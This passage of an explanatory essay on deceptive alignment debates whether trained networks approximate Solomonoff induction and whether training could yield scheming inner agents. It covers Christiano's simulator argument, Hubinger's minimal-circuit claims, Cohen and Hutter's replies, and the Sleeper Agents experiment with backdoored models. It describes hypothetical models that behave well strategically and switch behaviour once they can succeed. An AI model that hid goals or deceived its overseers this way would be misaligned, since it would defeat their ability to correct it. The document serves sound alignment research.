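A billion steps is far too few for life to evolve in a simulated universe, but it may be enough for a model to reason about who might be simulating it. Kosoy expected any danger to networks to come from this kind of reasoning.

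### Whether training would build an agent

Other objections concern the inner optimiser. One critic of Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits replied that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to favour small parameter values, not short running times or small circuits. The critic also argued that general search isn't the most efficient way to do the tasks that modern networks perform, so there is no reason to expect training to produce it.

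The same critic thought that Hubinger's proof could probably be adapted to small parameter values, so the dispute is again about whether search is efficient for real tasks. The two arguments also differ in aim, since Hubinger asked whether a time penalty could exclude deception in every case and his critic asked what usually happens.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter start by noting that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An AI system that did would be a terrible imitation of a human, and imitation training selects for good imitations. They then go through six arguments that systems trained to imitate people would be dangerous anyway, including Christiano's.

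They argue against Christiano by developing Cohen's 2021 point that an honest program could also make the anthropic update. They think an explanation without the intelligent beings is simpler, partly because those beings would have to not care how many resources their scheme used or that they would never learn whether it worked. They add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

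The last step shows how much else one would have to accept along with Christiano's argument, but it doesn't refute the argument. Matolcsi, for one, was willing to take the idea of simulators seriously. Cohen and Hutter also object that the agents need as many bits to locate the data as the honest program does, but the earlier count of bits already allows for this.

Cohen and Hutter's case against deceptive alignment is more specific to neural networks. Suppose a network contains a part that imitates people and a deceptive part that decides whether to pass the imitation on. During training, the only useful thing the deceptive part can do is approve. That takes no intelligence, so they argue that training should replace the deceptive part with a fixed "yes". Christiano made the same point in 2018 about the smallest circuit. Cohen and Hutter add that the deceptive part can't protect itself by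 approving every time, because training still adjusts its parameters.

They also question why the deceptive part would plan for later. It exists because it helps the network predict, which requires it to know how its choices affect the current calculation. It doesn't need to think of itself as a lasting thing on Earth whose parameters someone is about to change. Carlsmith found that GPT-4 could already explain deceptive alignment when asked. A network that predicts human text will contain facts about computers and training, but it can contain them without using them to choose its outputs.

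Cohen and Hutter admit that the argument about replacement isn't conclusive. It is weaker if the same parameters serve both parts, as they may in networks that reuse their weights. The argument is also limited to imitation. Cohen and Hutter see a real danger in long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of resemblance to humans. Hubinger considered deceptive alignment unlikely in purely predictive models and worried most about training after the predictive stage. The two sides therefore disagree less about imitation than it first appears, and neither side's argument settles what happens when developers train a good imitator further to achieve results.

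### Networks trained on random programs

In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues directly tested how close a network can come to Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each one for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 symbols of output. They then trained five types of network, each in three sizes, to predict the outputs. They trained each network on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 rounds of 128, and tested it on 6,000 sequences.

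Larger networks generally predicted better. All of them beat a benchmark calculated from the lengths of the programs that produced the data, though the researchers describe this benchmark as rather loose. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as they would be for Solomonoff induction. Transformers trained on these random programs also became slightly more accurate on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

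A second experiment used simpler random sources for which the best possible predictor is known. The largest transformers and the largest LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, both matched that predictor. But on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed while the LSTMs still performed adequately.

Grau-Moya and colleagues can't guarantee that a real network would approach the universal prior, even if they kept raising the limits on the programs. Their limit of 1,000 steps also excluded Christiano's evolved agents from the data. The experiment shows that networks can learn to predict the output of many short, fast programs, whose distribution is much closer to a cut-off prior than to the universal one.

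*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) extends the idea with a theory of training networks on random computation. Its machines must halt before their output counts, whereas Solomonoff's machines write output as they run. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Cowsik and colleagues in which the generator of random programs develops alongside the network. They also caution that in all such experiments, the sequences a network has seen, however many, do not determine what it will do with a new one. If it still predicts well, part of the explanation must be the network's own bias, which would be present without any synthetic data.

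### Which kind of simplicity networks favour

Researchers can study this bias by setting a network's parameters at random and checking what it computes before any training. Sterkenburg discusses such an experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who used a standard network whose inputs and outputs were bits. Simple functions appeared far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function roughly followed 2^-K̃, where K̃ is its complexity as measured by Lempel-Ziv compression. By that rule, a function that compresses to ten fewer bits appears about 1,000 times as often. The pattern hardly depended on how the researchers drew the random parameters.

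Mingard and colleagues saw a resemblance between their finding and Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but doubts that Solomonoff's theory adds anything to it. Every probability distribution favours whatever has a short description in some code, so a match with one popular compression method identifies a particular bias without showing that it is a proxy for a universal one.

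The difference matters for Christiano's argument. Lempel-Ziv compression looks for chunks that repeat. It compresses 010101 very well but barely compresses the binary digits of π, although a short program prints them. The same is true of other data whose only short description is a program that takes a long time to run. Agents in a simulated universe depend on that kind of simplicity, so a bias of the Lempel-Ziv type would give them no advantage.

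*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a related complaint. It calls compressors and networks trained to predict data "weak tests of Solomonoff-like induction", and favours running large numbers of small machines and counting how often each output appears. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) takes the opposite view. It starts from the observation that a language model, together with its pseudo-random choice of words, is a deterministic Turing machine. This is correct, but it is also true of a spelling checker, so it is far from enough to show that language models approximate Solomonoff induction.

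Mathematical results on parameters suggest a bias towards small circuits. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks (those with many units in each layer), a disproportionately large share of parameter settings compute something that a much narrower network could also compute. Hubinger's reply about fixed size requires this, since the simpler behaviour leaves more parameters free. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite Jacot, who showed that for one kind of network, under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of the parameters is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function.

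It isn't yet clear whether ordinary training methods minimise Jacot's measure, or whether the bias towards narrow networks extends to all short programs. If networks favour small circuits, that rules out Christiano's civilisations but leaves open his 2018 question of whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive. Hubinger once hoped that a circuit prior would prevent deception, but by 2024 he no longer thought it would.

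Belrose and Pope briefly mention two other biases that they think disfavour scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. Networks are also biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle sign that it can now succeed. The first argument is weaker once a model can write down its reasoning.

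Ebtekar and colleagues want to measure program length relative to what the predictor already has, which for a trained network could include its parameters. In the earlier comparison with the agents, the honest program needed 10,000 bits, mostly to specify the random history of our world. If a network has already learned most of that history, an honest prediction might need only another 150 bits. The agents needed 210 bits for their universe, their channel and their decision to try, before they guessed anything, so their program would now be longer unless the stored knowledge shortened it too. It might, since human writing includes many descriptions of simple universes.

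### Search, objectives and strategy

A simplicity bias does not establish that a network contains an agent. Deception in the sense of the 2019 theory has three conditions, each of which needs different evidence: the network must carry out a search, the search must serve the network's own objective, and the network must predict well because that helps with the objective.

Good predictions alone don't show that a network is searching. In the tic-tac-toe example, a stored table and a program that plays out every continuation choose equally good moves. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the calculations inside the network and change them to see whether the output changes as it would if the network were searching. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared their transformer's predictions with those of the best possible predictor. The two matched almost exactly, so they suggest that the transformer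 also averages over many possible sources. Even if it does, averaging over sources is different from searching for the output that best serves a goal.

Search is easier to recognise in a model that writes out several plans and compares them, or in a system like the hospital planner, where the designers built the search. But we can recognise a search without knowing what goal it serves. A model that writes out plans may be searching for ways to reach a goal people gave it in its instructions, without having one of its own.

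The best-known evidence about learned objectives comes from behaviour in new situations. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway. Its behaviour fitted "go right" better than "get the coin", so it had learned something other than what its designers intended. But a simple habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent represented either goal or searched for ways to reach it. The agent also had no reason to hide what it was doing.

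Evidence of strategic good behaviour is the hardest to get, because a model that behaves well strategically looks exactly like an honest one. In the exchange with Belrose and Pope, Hubinger cited his Sleeper Agents experiments, in which he and his colleagues deliberately trained language models to switch to unwanted behaviour in certain circumstances, then trained them further to behave well. The further training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger took this to disprove the idea that training naturally eliminates such reasoning.

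Another participant objected that the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves. The experiment shows that a hidden behaviour can survive later training on something else, but not that a model would develop one as a means to some other goal. The objection is correct, although the result does count against any confident claim that training will always replace a deceptive part with a fixed "yes". Because the researchers built in the switch, the models resemble switcher from the toy mixture rather than Christiano's agents.
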